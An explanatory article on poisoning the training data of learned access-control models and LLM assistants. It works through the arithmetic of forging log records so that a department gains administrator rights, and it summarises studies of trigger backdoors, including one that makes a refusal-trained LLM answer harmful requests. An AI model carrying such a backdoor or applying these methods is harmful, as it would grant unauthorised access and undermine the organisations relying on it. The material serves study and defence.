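# Data poisoning that teaches a model to link user attributes with elevated privileges: how it works, how to detect it and how to trace it

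## What the attack is and which systems it could affect

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data, the examples it learns from, so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. Access control is the part of an information system that determines who may read a file, change a setting or hold administrator rights. Poisoning can affect access control when a model learns to make access decisions from records of earlier ones. An attacker who can write to those records can add or alter entries so that people from one department appear to receive administrator rights routinely. A model trained on the altered records may learn to treat belonging to that department as a reason to grant those rights.

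An identity attribute is a recorded fact about a user, such as a department, job title or email domain. A privileged request asks for access that only a few people should have, such as administrator rights or payroll data. The attack teaches the model to link the two, which causes false permits, where the model grants access that the policy forbids. (A false denial is the opposite error, where the model refuses access that the policy allows.) The attacker then needs only an account with the right attribute, which may not be hard to get where many contractors share an email domain. The model also grants the same access to everyone else with that attribute.

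### Roles and rules

Without a learned model, an administrator decides in advance who gets access and records the decision. The simplest record is a list attached to each file or folder, with an entry for every user who may use it. *Machine Learning in Access Control* (Nobi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) explains that such lists are very hard to maintain because the administrator has to manage every user and every resource separately. In role-based access control, the administrator attaches permissions to roles and assigns people to those roles, so when someone changes jobs, their permissions change with their role. Large organisations tend to accumulate too many roles, and some people end up with access they should not have.

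Attribute-based access control (ABAC) uses written rules about attributes of the user, the resource and the situation. To reserve a department's resource for its sales manager, an administrator writes a rule that the user's "job_role" must equal "sales_manager", and the system checks each request against it. Choosing the attributes, assigning them and writing the rules is slow work that requires skill.

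The sales-manager rule legitimately links an identity attribute with access, so an investigator cannot treat every such link as a fault. A link is a fault if nobody authorised it or if it has lost its other conditions. For example, the policy lets sales managers open the sales forecasts, but the model has learned that they may open anything. A reviewer can find this kind of error in a written policy by reading the rules.

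### When a neural network replaces the policy

In *Toward Deep Learning Based Access Control*, Nobi, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) replaced the written policy entirely with a neural network. They objected that administrators leave some users with access they should not have, to save work, and others without access they need, for the sake of security. Their system, DLBAC, is a learned access model, meaning a model trained on past decisions or examples that makes or recommends access decisions. It uses metadata, the raw name–value pairs that an organisation's applications already hold about users and resources, such as join dates, access times and logs of earlier accesses. Under ABAC, an administrator might reduce a customer's join date, spending history and credit history to one attribute, "status = platinum", whereas DLBAC uses the raw fields directly.

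Each training record holds a user's metadata, a resource's metadata and one binary digit per operation, 1 for grant and 0 for deny. With four operations, the digits 1 1 0 1 mean that the user may carry out the first, second and fourth. The software encodes the metadata as a vector x, and the network computes from it a probability p for each operation. The system grants the operation if p clears a threshold, which Nobi and colleagues set at 0.5 throughout. Training adjusts the network so as to reduce the binary cross-entropy, which for a record with label y is

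−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The label y is the recorded decision. The formula has no term for whether that decision was legitimate, and attackers exploit this by poisoning the data.

When a request arrives, a component that Nobi and colleagues call the decision engine takes the user, the resource and the operation, looks up the metadata in internal databases, runs the network and returns a decision to grant or refuse access. This process involves no explicit rule that a reviewer could read.

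Nobi and colleagues tested the approach on eight synthetic datasets and two from Amazon, holding back a fifth of each for testing. On most of the balanced datasets, the networks granted fewer than 5% of the requests that the policy forbade and more than 95% of those it allowed. Rhapsody, a program that extracts readable rules from access logs, was just as good at refusing forbidden requests but granted only 20% to 85% of the allowed ones. So an organisation that insists on readable rules mined from its logs may wrongly deny more requests.

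Results on the Amazon data were worse. The larger set has 32,769 records of people manually granting or refusing employees access to resources, and about 93% of them are grants. The networks trained on it leaned towards granting access and had a high false-permit rate. They learned this bias from the past decisions, without any attacker. In the smaller Amazon set, some users with identical attribute values hold different permissions. Real access histories can therefore contain contradictions, so a planted record that contradicts its neighbours may not stand out.

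Nobi and colleagues tried to explain the network's decisions. One method they used, Integrated Gradients, scores how much each field contributed to a decision. They applied it to a user, Dave, who had access to one resource, and found that two of his user fields had the most influence. They then copied those two values to Carol, whom the network had refused access to a different resource, and the network granted her request. They repeated this on all 4,581 refused records for one operation, overwriting fields in order of influence with values from a record that had access. The first change, to a resource field, turned about 5% of the refusals into grants. The second, to a user field, raised the share to about a third. It rose past half with further changes, then fell below 40% at the sixth, probably because the altered records no longer resembled anything in the training data. These were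 synthetic organisations with legitimate rules, so the sensitivity doesn't indicate a fault, but it shows that a decision can depend on one or two fields without anyone having documented it.

Their other method trains a decision tree, a readable chain of yes/no conditions, to imitate the network's probabilities. They limited the tree to a depth of eight and describe the result as an approximation. An approximation of the policy could leave out a link that affects one small department, so a reviewer who reads the tree could miss it.

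An ABAC administrator changes the policy by editing a rule, while a DLBAC administrator retrains the network or fine-tunes it (continues its training on new examples). Nobi and colleagues suggest running the network alongside a role-based system and, when the two disagree and the role-based decision prevails, using that decision as training data. This is sensible, but it means an attacker who never touched the original log could poison the model through a later update.

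### Models that decide and models that advise

DLBAC is a research prototype. *Machine Learning in Access Control: A Taxonomy* (Nobi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) is useful for seeing where else the problem could arise. It separates work in which a model helps people write or maintain a policy from work in which the model itself is the policy.

Much of the work on systems that help with access control is on policy mining, in which a program reads access logs and proposes ABAC rules. A poisoned log could also produce a bad rule, but a person could read the rule and remove it before it took effect. Some of these systems are less transparent than they look. Polisma (Jabal et al., 2020) mines rules from data but sends any request the rules don't cover to two trained classifiers, which an auditor who read only the rules would miss.

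Access recommenders in identity-governance software, which tracks who holds which roles and entitlements, can advise on some assignments and decide others. Ni and colleagues built an early research version in 2009. The 2025 taxonomy describes it as a classifier that learns from existing assignments which roles a new user should receive and which entitlements a role should gain when the organisation adds an application. It selects the relevant attributes before training. Its false-positive rate ranged from 0 to 5% and its false-negative rate from 0 to 30%. It automated about 70% of assignments and needed a person's help with the other 30%, where it only advised. In practice, the model can end up deciding those too if the approver accepts nearly every recommendation.

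In risk scoring, the model rates how suspicious a request looks and the system acts on the rating. The taxonomy's example is a 2020 hospital prototype by Srivastava and colleagues, whose inputs include access time, location, request frequency and the sensitivity of the resource. These inputs mostly describe the situation rather than the user. The attack could affect such a model only if somebody added department, job title or email domain to its inputs. A poisoned model would then give the favoured group low risk scores, which may be harder to notice than an outright grant of access.

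Other published systems let the model make the access decision. EPDE-ML, by Liu and colleagues in 2021, trains a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) on user attributes and earlier access-control information, and the forest permits or denies each request. *Certified unlearning for a trustworthy machine learning-based access control administration* (Martínez Llamas, Preuveneers and Joosen, 2025) treats the learned model as a complement to hand-written authorisation rules, partly to detect unusual requests. How much harm a poisoned model could do alongside such rules depends on which takes precedence when they disagree. If a written refusal always stands, the model cannot grant a request that the rules forbid.

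Language-model assistants are the newest systems that the attack could affect, and the taxonomy, which covers literature through the end of 2024, has no category for them. A company connects a model to its internal tools and includes the user's role or department in the text that the model receives with each question. An assistant that only drafts answers for a help-desk worker is advisory, but one that has its own credentials and can reset a password or fetch a salary file makes an access decision when it acts, even if nobody in the company thinks of it that way.

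### What poisoning can aim at

A poisoned record is a training example that the attacker added or altered. Attackers can want quite different things from such records, and the literature usually distinguishes four aims:

- General damage. The model gets worse across the board. In access control this means a rise in wrong grants and refusals everywhere, which users would soon complain about.
- One chosen input. The model errs on a single case, for example one named person's request for one server, and behaves normally otherwise.
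- A backdoor. The model has learned a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger.
- A subpopulation. The model's output changes for one naturally occurring group and stays the same for everybody else.

Writers use "backdoor" in different ways. *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems* (2024), a white paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, uses the term for adding code to a model so that it works normally until the attacker supplies a specific input. Poisoned data can create a backdoor without added code, because the training examples contain both the trigger and the response.

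Teaching a model to link a department with elevated privileges is normally a subpopulation attack, because the department existed before the attack and has real members. An email domain marks a subpopulation if four hundred contractors share it, but it is a trigger if the attacker registered it last month and no legitimate user has it. A subpopulation attack may be easier to find because members of a real department make requests every day, so the production logs may already contain some false permits. A trigger that only the attacker has produces no such evidence until the attacker uses it.

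Nobi and colleagues warn that a DLBAC network can absorb human biases and errors from its training data. An administrator who spent years granting excess privileges to a favoured team could therefore produce the same learned link as an attacker, and investigators cannot tell from the model alone which of the two happened.

### Attacks on a model with clean training data

A requester can also get a false permit out of a correctly trained model by falsifying attributes when making the request. Security researchers call this evasion. Nobi, Krishnan and Sandhu studied it in a separate 2022 paper on adversarial attacks. According to the taxonomy, they manipulated user and resource information in simulated environments until the network granted access that it should have refused. Constraints specific to access control blocked some of these attacks but not all. For example, an attacker cannot change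 every field, and a job title that the decision engine fetches from the personnel database is much harder to fake than one the user types in. The requester may also hide an attribute, hoping that the model treats a missing value favorably.

An investigator can often distinguish evasion from poisoning by comparing the attributes the model received with the authoritative record at that time. If they differ, the first place to look is the request or the directory. If they match and the model still granted access that the policy forbids, the attributes were not forged at request time, and the cause may be poisoned training data or ordinary model error.

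In prompt injection, an attack on language models, the attacker places instructions in text that the model will read, such as an email or a shared document, and the model follows them as if they came from its operator. The attack doesn't change the trained model, and its effect normally ends once the text is no longer in the model's input. A poisoned model, by contrast, has the fault in every conversation, including those where the prompt contains only a true statement of the user's department.

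### The state of direct evidence

There is very little published evidence of poisoning in learned access control. The taxonomy, which covers research from 2006 to the end of 2024, cites the 2022 evasion study on adversarial methods and reports finding no other work on the problem. It includes no experiment that corrupts an access model's training history and then measures who gains access.

More recent work has tested more widely without clearly closing that gap. In *Toward secure and practical machine learning-based access control*, Balogun, GhasemiGol and colleagues (2026) built learned access models on five deep-learning designs and ran black-box attacks against them, in which the attacker cannot see inside the model. They report "general vulnerabilities" across the systems, on both synthetic and real-world data. The abstract presents these as attacks on the models and does not mention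 poisoned training data. Martínez Llamas and colleagues study how to make an access model unlearn particular data, to revert old policies and correct misbehaviour, and evaluate their method on real-world data.

We can't tell from this evidence whether such an attack has happened in a working organisation. The taxonomy reviews research papers, not incident reports, and a company that discovered such a fault would have little reason to publicise it. Outside researchers would also struggle to look for one, because the taxonomy lists only thirteen public real-world datasets for the whole field, and many public datasets are anonymised or incomplete.

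The access-control literature describes working prototypes that meet the preconditions for this attack. They take user attributes as input, learn from past decisions as if those were correct, and have no human-readable policy. Experiments are needed to show whether a few corrupted records can create a false link between an attribute and a privilege, and most of the relevant experiments so far have used other kinds of classifier.

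## How a few corrupted records change who gets access

This section uses an invented example log to show the arithmetic of the attack. The log records one company's past decisions on 50,000 access requests. Of these, 2,000 were privileged requests, and approvers granted 200 (10%). The logistics department made 40 of the privileged requests, and approvers granted 2 (5%).

An attacker who can write to the log adds 60 records, which make up 0.12% of the log. Each shows an approver granting a privileged request from a member of Logistics. A slice is a subset of records that share chosen attribute values. The slice of privileged requests from Logistics now contains 62 approvals out of 100. Across the company, the approval rate for privileged requests rises only from 10% to 12.6%.

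If the model grants a request whenever its estimated probability of approval reaches 50%, the attacker needs only 36 added approvals, not 60, because 36 bring the slice to 38 approvals out of 76. In general, the number needed is the slice's refusals minus its approvals, here 38 − 2. A department with ten times the requests and the same approval rate would take 360 records, and getting the model to grant privileged requests across the whole company would take 1,600. In theory, then, attacking a small department takes the fewest records.

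The odds of approval in a slice are its approvals divided by its refusals, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The 60 records move the odds from 2/38 to 62/38, a 31-fold increase, which raises the log-odds by ln(31), or about 3.4. Logistic regression and most neural networks with a yes/no output add up evidence in log-odds before converting the total to a probability. Suppose the poisoned model adds 3.4 to the log-odds of every privileged request from Logistics. A request that a clean model would rate at 1% then rises to 24%, one at 5% rises to 62%, and one at 10% rises to 77.5%. Any request that the clean model would rate above about 3% now clears the threshold.

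### Why training accepts the false records

Training adjusts the model to lower its cross-entropy loss. Suppose the model gives the same probability p to every request in a slice with a approvals and r refusals. The total loss on the slice is

−[a ln p + r ln(1 − p)]

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives p = a/(a + r), so the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the slice's recorded approval rate. On the poisoned Logistics slice, the loss is about 188 if the model stays at the old 5% and about 66 if it moves to 62%, so training pushes it towards 62%.

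A spurious correlation is a pattern in the training data that does not reflect the rule the developers want the model to learn. The planted link between Logistics and privileged access is spurious, but learning it lowers the loss in the same way as learning a genuine pattern, such as finance staff receiving access to payroll. Only records that contradict the link can counteract it, and the slice has 38 of them. The tens of thousands of requests from other departments contain little information about what Logistics staff should get when they ask for administrator rights.

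The attack also depends on concentrating the false records. If the attacker spread the same 60 approvals across all departments in proportion to their privileged requests, each department's approval rate would rise by less than three percentage points.

Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, prove a version of this argument for an idealised learner whose prediction for any record depends only on the record's group. To minimise its errors on the training data, such a learner has to output the most common label in each group, so an attacker who flips more than half of a group's labels controls the group's prediction. Real models don't separate groups this completely, but they can come close. Gupta and colleagues draw on Vitaly Feldman's theoretical result that when a dataset contains many rare groups, a model has to memorise some of them to predict well. The same memorisation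 that lets a model learn the peculiarities of a small department can also let it learn false ones from corrupted records.

### Models that can combine fields and models that cannot

The 62% figure is based on a model that can treat "Logistics and privileged" as a combination. Decision trees can do this by testing the sensitivity of the resource at one branch and the department at the next, and neural networks with hidden layers can do it too. Plain logistic regression cannot, because it has a single weight for Logistics that applies both to privileged requests and to ordinary ones, such as opening a shipping schedule.

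Suppose that Logistics also made 960 ordinary requests, and that approvers granted 90% of ordinary requests in every department. A logistic regression with one weight for sensitivity and one for Logistics, fitted to the poisoned log, estimates the chance of approval for a privileged request from Logistics at about 21%, up from about 10%. The Logistics weight applies to all of the department's requests, so the estimate for ordinary ones also rises, from 90% to about 94%. Privileged requests stay below the threshold, and the false records needed to push them over it would raise approval rates for ordinary requests further. A developer who adds a combined "Logistics and privileged" field by hand, which is a common way to improve such models, removes this protection.

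Gupta and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they poisoned one group in a synthetic dataset with two features. The logistic regression's decision boundary hardly moved, because correctly labelled points from neighbouring groups supported it. A two-layer network with 300 nodes was flexible enough to shift its boundary to fit the poisoned group.

### Adding, changing and losing records

An attacker can reach the same 50% in the example log by three routes.

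| What happens to the log | Records affected | Logistics slice afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody adds false approvals | 36 | 38 approved of 76 |
| Somebody changes refusals into approvals | 18 | 20 approved of 40 |
| Refusals go missing | 36 | 2 approved of 4 |

An attacker may be able to add records without access to the database. Someone who controls an approver's account can submit requests and approve them, and the log will accurately record those approvals. Changing labels requires write access to existing entries but takes half as many records as adding new ones, because each change removes a refusal and adds an approval.

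Losing 36 refusals multiplies the odds by 19, as adding 36 approvals does, but it leaves only four records. Many training methods penalise large weights supported by so little data, so the model would probably rely more on what it learned from other departments. Refusals can also disappear without an attacker, for example if a ticketing system keeps only completed requests.

The evidence on missing records is thin and indirect. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who could choose which genuine records a model received but not alter them. They mainly tested tabular foundation models, which read labelled table rows when making a prediction instead of training on them. The attacker filled up to a fifth of the 2,000 rows with correctly labelled records close to the opposite class. Average accuracy on network-intrusion data stayed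 above 99%. This is only mildly reassuring, because they tried one selection strategy, aimed at causing general errors, and did not test removing records in which a particular group was refused access.

*On the Robustness of Machine Learning Training in Security Sensitive Environments* (Severi, 2024) shows that selective loss can cause targeted harm in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model by sending in updates. An attacker who interfered with the network connections of selected participants could lower the model's performance on chosen data while keeping it stable elsewhere. The result supports the idea that losing selected log entries could also cause targeted harm, but it can't be used to estimate how many refusals would have to be lost, because an update contains far more information than a log entry.

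### Experiments on whole groups

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced the subpopulation attack and reported the experiments closest to the Logistics example. The attacker can only add records to the training set, and cannot see the existing records, see the model's parameters or alter the inputs that the finished model receives. However, the attacker is assumed to have a separate dataset drawn from the same population, to know the model's architecture and loss function, and to have enough computing power to train a comparable model. An insider might well have more than this, since many employees can read old access tickets, while an outsider might have no similar data at all.

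The attacker chooses the group in one of two ways:

- Matching attributes. The group is everyone who shares certain recorded values, such as an education level, race and gender. Choosing a department or an email domain works the same way.
- Clustering. The attacker trains a model on the separate dataset, looks at how it represents the records internally, and lets an algorithm sort them into clusters. This finds groups that a model already tends to separate from the rest, whether or not they have a name.

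The attacker then takes records of that group from the separate dataset, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the training set. Jagielski and colleagues measured target damage, the rise in error on members of the group that neither the attacker nor the model had seen. They also measured the rise in error for everyone else.

Of their datasets, UCI Adult is the most like an access log. It lists personal attributes from census data, with a yes/no label for whether each person earns more than $50,000 a year. The model was a small neural network with one hidden layer and 83.7% accuracy before poisoning. The table below gives the rise in error, in percentage points, when the attacker added half as many records as the group had, the same number, or twice as many.

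| Group chosen by | Half | Same number | Twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes, most damaged group | 31 | 47 | 25 |
| Attributes, average of the five most damaged | 14 | 21 | 19.5 |
| Clustering, most damaged group | 33 | 38 | 67 |
| Clustering, average of the five most damaged | 19 | 34 | 37 |

The attacker in the example log adds 60 records to 40 honest ones, a ratio of 1.5, which lies between the last two columns of the table. The attacks in the table used very few poisoned records. The one with the highest figure, 67 points, used 48 by Jagielski and colleagues' count.

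The table covers only the worst-affected groups, so an attacker who wants to target one particular department should expect less damage on average. Choosing groups by clustering nearly always did more damage than choosing them by attributes, but an attacker seeking administrator rights needs a group they can join, and an unnamed cluster may be of little use to them. Adding more poisoned records did not always increase the damage. For groups chosen by attributes, the damage was lower with twice as many poisoned records as group members than with equal numbers, which Jagielski and colleagues attribute to the unpredictable way neural networks converge.

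They also attacked image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, adding 126 data points raised the error on one group by 74 percentage points. On UTKFace, a set of face photographs that the model sorted by gender, adding 29 data points raised the error on one group by 50 percentage points. Each attack increased the size of the training data by about half a percent.

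In the UTKFace tests, Jagielski and colleagues chose groups by race and age, and the attack still worked even though the model received only pixels and had no field for either attribute. A learned access model might likewise pick up a false link to a department that is not among its inputs, if other fields such as cost centre or office location reveal it.

Knowing the architecture helped the attacker a lot. When Jagielski and colleagues formed the CIFAR-10 groups with a different network from the victim's, average damage to the five worst-hit groups fell from about 62 points to 16. An attacker who knows only that some model reads the log may therefore do much less harm with the same number of records. That test used clusters, though, whereas an attacker who targets a department can read its name from the record.

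### When the wanted error is an approval

Target damage counts all errors, so in an access system it would combine false denials with false permits, although only false permits help this attacker. Jagielski and colleagues note that their definition adapts easily to an attacker who wants one particular output, and their method already gives all the added records the same label. If the system can only permit or deny, every error on a request that should be denied is a false permit.

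In a slice of mostly refusals, nearly all the new errors would therefore be false permits. A clean model that refused all 40 of the original Logistics requests would be wrong about 2 of them. A poisoned model that granted all 40 would be wrong about 38, a rise of 90 percentage points. None of the UCI Adult attacks raised errors by nearly that much, and Jagielski and colleagues report that no group fell to zero accuracy. Real records have other fields, such as job title and seniority, which still lower the probability that the model grants some requests. The example log omits those fields, so it represents the attack at its strongest.

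*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (Rose, Suya and Evans, 2023) describes an experiment that more closely matches unwanted approvals. It also used UCI Adult, but each target group contained only people with the negative label, those earning $50,000 or less. The attack succeeded if the poisoned model gave at least half of them the positive label. If "over $50,000" stands for "approve", the experiment measures how many poisoned records it takes to turn refusals into approvals for a group that shares up to three attributes.

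### Why some groups are easier to target

Rose and colleagues formed 4,338 such groups. In 1,602 of them, more than a third, the clean model already gave at least half the members the wrong positive label, so no attack was needed. An access model with this kind of weakness would wrongly grant access to members of a group even if nobody had poisoned its data.

For the remaining 2,736 groups, they used stronger methods than simple label flipping to search for the smallest successful attack, measured as a fraction of the clean training set. That fraction varied widely, even between groups that look alike. For example, two groups of women in clerical jobs were similar in size, and the clean model classified both perfectly. Poisoning the group recorded as "unmarried" took added records equal to about 2% of the training set, while poisoning the group recorded as "not in family" took about 7%.

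The attack was predictably harder when a model had to perform much worse on other records to misclassify the group. Rose and colleagues measured this by taking the best model they could find that misclassified at least half the group and comparing its loss on the clean data with the clean model's loss. If the two losses were close, the attack was easy, because the group's predictions could change without affecting anyone else's. The group's predictions were harder to change if its records sat among similar records with the correct label. Neither group size nor the clean model's accuracy on the group predicted difficulty by itself.

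This measure is hard to apply by eye, but Rose and colleagues also found an easier one. Among selected groups of similar size, attacks were easier when more people with the same attributes genuinely had the positive label. Similarly, in the example log, if approvers had legitimately granted 13 of the 40 Logistics requests instead of 2, the attacker would need only 14 extra approvals to reach 50%. A department whose members sometimes have good reason to receive administrator rights may therefore be an easier target than one whose members never do. This is only a rough guide, because attack difficulty still varied widely among groups with a similar share of positive labels.

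All of these results come from linear models, which have the same limitation as the logistic regression above unless somebody adds combined fields. This may partly explain why attacking even the easier clerical group took poisoned records equal to 2% of the training set, compared with the 0.12% calculated for a model that can combine fields.

### Larger models and smaller groups

Gupta and colleagues tested whether more complex models are easier to poison. They ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on UCI Adult, internet comments labelled for toxicity, and photographs of celebrities. Their attacker changed the labels of existing records. In the stronger setting, poisoned records outnumbered clean ones in the target group by two to one.

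At that strength, average target damage was higher in the largest model than in the smallest by 89% on UCI Adult, 45% on the comments and 22% on the photographs. At a ratio of one to one, the differences were 82%, 27% and zero. On this evidence, larger models of similar design are usually more susceptible, most clearly on tabular data. The UCI Adult models ranged from logistic regression to neural networks of several sizes, so part of the difference there probably reflects how well each model can combine fields.

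The damage was also greatest in absolute terms on the tabular data. For a group making up 3% of the training set, it reached about 80 percentage points on UCI Adult, compared with about 35 on the comments and 25 on the photographs. Gupta and colleagues suspect this is because the attributes defining the group are fields in the table, whereas a model has to infer hair colour or age from a photograph. They did not test this explanation separately. If they are right, access models are vulnerable too, because department and job title are usually explicit fields.

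Their results on small groups suggest the opposite. Even strong attacks caused average damage of only 4 and 9 points to the smallest groups in the comments and the photographs. The damage can also depend heavily on the model. For a medium-sized group of 314 non-toxic comments mentioning Buddhism, it was 2% in the smallest language model and 82% in a larger one.

Gupta and colleagues' finding appears to conflict with that of Rose and colleagues, who found no relation between a group's size and how hard it is to poison. The two findings could both hold, because the teams measured different things. Gupta and colleagues poisoned a fixed proportion of each group, so a large group received many more false labels than a small one. Rose and colleagues counted how many false records the attack needed for each group.

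A model may fail to learn anything specific about a slice of only 40 requests, so 36 or 60 records may not always be enough. However, in the UCI Adult experiments of Jagielski and colleagues, the attribute-matched groups had between 10 and 100 members, and poisoning heavily affected some of them. For a table with an explicit department field, I would give those results more weight than the ones from comments and photographs, but nobody seems to have run the comparison on access data.

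### Recent tests on tabular models

Newer work on tabular data confirms that the effect of poisoning depends heavily on the type of model. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) tested a simple attack in which the attacker copies one record exactly, gives the copy the wrong label and substitutes it for another record in the data. Across 30 datasets, a single false copy reversed 98.7% of the predictions that a random forest had made correctly, compared with 52% for CatBoost, which builds its decision trees one after another so that each corrects the last, and 1.8% for logistic regression.

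Two tabular foundation models, TabICL and TabPFN, reversed their predictions in 53% and 65% of cases, and three copies of the false record reversed almost all of their predictions. Because these models read the records when they make a prediction, a false record takes effect without retraining, and the attacker can delete it afterwards. An organisation that connects such a model directly to its live access log would have no training run at which to inspect the data.

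In the same experiments, a single false record hardly changed performance on the other test records, so one false approval for one Logistics employee would probably not get the rest of the department approved. The attacker would have to repeat the association across varied records to do that. In the foundation models, a single false copy also never outweighed a genuine, correctly labelled duplicate already in the data. Access logs often contain near-identical requests, which may protect routine cases better than unusual ones. However, all 30 datasets had only numerical fields, while department and job title are categories, so these results may not carry over to access records.

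Attacks without a specific target have a much smaller effect. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN with XGBoost, a widely used tree-based model, on 49 classification datasets. The poisoning attack that most harmed XGBoost lowered its average score from 0.828 to 0.782 and TabPFN's from 0.854 to 0.828. Even with a small average loss, the effect on one group could be severe, because averaging over all records would largely hide it.

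### Real attributes and artificial triggers

In several studies, researchers have poisoned tabular models by planting a backdoor with an artificial trigger. Nassiri and colleagues set selected fields to ten standard deviations above their average, a value that hardly any genuine record would have, and labelled those records harmless. With ten such rows among 2,000, the two foundation models classified 96% to 100% of malicious traffic carrying the trigger as harmless. Relabelling 5% of the rows without adding a trigger left accuracy above 99%, so the false labels had a strong effect only when the rows shared a distinctive feature.

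Conventionally trained models have the same weakness. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) planted triggers in tables with both numerical and categorical fields. On one dataset, XGBoost kept an accuracy of about 85% while the trigger worked at least 98% of the time, even at the lowest poisoning setting they tried.

Artificial triggers need so few records because no uncorrupted record contradicts them. If the attacker in the example log used an email domain that no employee had, there would be no refusals to outweigh. Logistics is a real department, so the attacker has to outweigh the 38 refusals already in the log. The success rates of trigger attacks therefore overstate what the same number of records would achieve with Logistics.

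A real attribute, however, spares the attacker any work when making the request. A trigger must be in the input, so somebody has to alter the request or control the field that contains it. If the model has learned to link a department with elevated privileges, an ordinary request with truthful attributes is enough. The effect also reaches people who were not in the data when the attacker corrupted it. An employee who transfers to Logistics a year later and asks for administrator rights by mistake could receive them without knowing that anyone had tampered with the log.

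## How the same association enters language models and agents

A language-model assistant receives the user's department or email domain as text in the prompt, along with the request. It replies with either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured command that another program carries out, for example to add someone to the administrators' group.

Training works much as it does in DLBAC, except that the model learns to predict text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers, also called parameters) to reduce

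−Σ log p(token | all the tokens before it)

If the training text repeatedly contains a request from Logistics followed by "access granted", making "access granted" more likely after similar requests reduces the training loss, whether or not the original grants were legitimate.

A language model also can't verify an attribute. The system may fetch "Department: Finance" from the staff directory, and a user may type "I work in Finance", but both reach the model as tokens. A developer can train the model to trust only the directory entry, but that trust is another learned association that corrupted examples can weaken.

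Developers usually train a language model in several stages, and different people can write to the data at each one.

| Stage | What the model learns from | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Very large text collections, mostly from the public web | Anyone who can publish or edit a page that the developer collects |
| Fine-tuning | Example requests with the desired answers | Staff, contractors, dataset suppliers, and people whose old tickets become examples |
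| Preference training | People's choices between two answers | Hired annotators, and users if the developer trains on their feedback |
| Agent training | Recordings of an agent doing tasks | Whoever supplies the recordings, and whoever controls a page or tool that the agent used |

### Pretraining text

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute ran the largest experiment so far on poisoned pretraining data (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, October 2025). They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the training text. The usual amount of text was about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, which came to 260 billion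 tokens for the largest model. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. They ran every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

Souly and colleagues tested whether poisoned documents could teach a model to write normally until a trigger phrase appeared and gibberish after it. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. They measured the effect with perplexity, a score that is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. They saw no successful attack with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, the attack succeeded at all four model sizes, and perplexity rose by more than 200.

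Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but this did not protect it, presumably because almost none of that text contained the trigger.

For someone investigating access decisions, the main lesson is to count suspicious documents rather than dismiss them because they are a tiny share of the data. The number 250 doesn't carry over to access decisions, which could take more documents or fewer. To grant access wrongly, a model has to recognise a privileged request, connect it with the user's attribute and produce a valid approval. Souly and colleagues tested a simpler behaviour, writing gibberish, because they could measure it during pretraining. They leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data, and they did not test agents that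 take harmful actions in particular contexts. The result also applies better to an email domain that an attacker registered last month than to the words "finance department", which appear throughout ordinary web text.

Souly and colleagues also tested a subtler behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They continued training a half-trained public Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters on data that was 0.1% to 5% poisoned. The number of poisoned examples again predicted success better than their share of the data did. Triggers that only resembled the real one rarely caused the switch. If a poisoned access assistant were as precise, a tester who misspelled the attacker's email domain would get a normal refusal.

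Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switch backdoor, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish-producing backdoors survived later training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Hubinger and colleagues found in the same year that backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models, but they had not planted theirs during pretraining.

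Many people could get 250 documents into a pretraining dataset. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues (2023) that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset. But an outsider who wants administrator rights at one company would have to guess, perhaps years ahead, which model the company will use and how its prompts will describe users, so the later stages look more useful to that attacker.

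### Fine-tuning examples

An organisation that builds its own access assistant often fine-tunes an existing model on its old help-desk tickets. Anyone who could write or approve those tickets could influence the training data. Souly and colleagues note that developers also buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors and that an attacker could get a job with one, although researchers have studied this route less than poisoning through the public web.

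Their fine-tuning experiment is closer to an access decision than the gibberish one, because the model learned to grant something it should refuse. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. In the poisoned examples, harmful requests with the trigger received full answers. An equal number of clean examples showed the model refusing harmful requests without the trigger, and the rest of the data was harmless. Whether the attack worked depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even as the total data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They found the same pattern when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. Without the trigger, the models still refused, and the poisoning had no substantial effect on the Llama model's scores on standard language tests. However, the trigger never appeared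 with a refusal in the training data, whereas tickets from a real department would normally include some refusals.

The closest match to a poisoned identity attribute is an informal demonstration. In *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, an engineer describes fine-tuning a model that checks emails for fraud so that it confidently classifies any message from one domain as safe, however malicious. This took fewer than 100 examples and half an hour on one graphics processor. An email domain is an identity attribute, and "safe" works much like a permit, so the attack on access decisions looks plausible. However, the engineer controlled the whole training process, while an insider who files false tickets controls only a few of the examples and not how the company trains on them.

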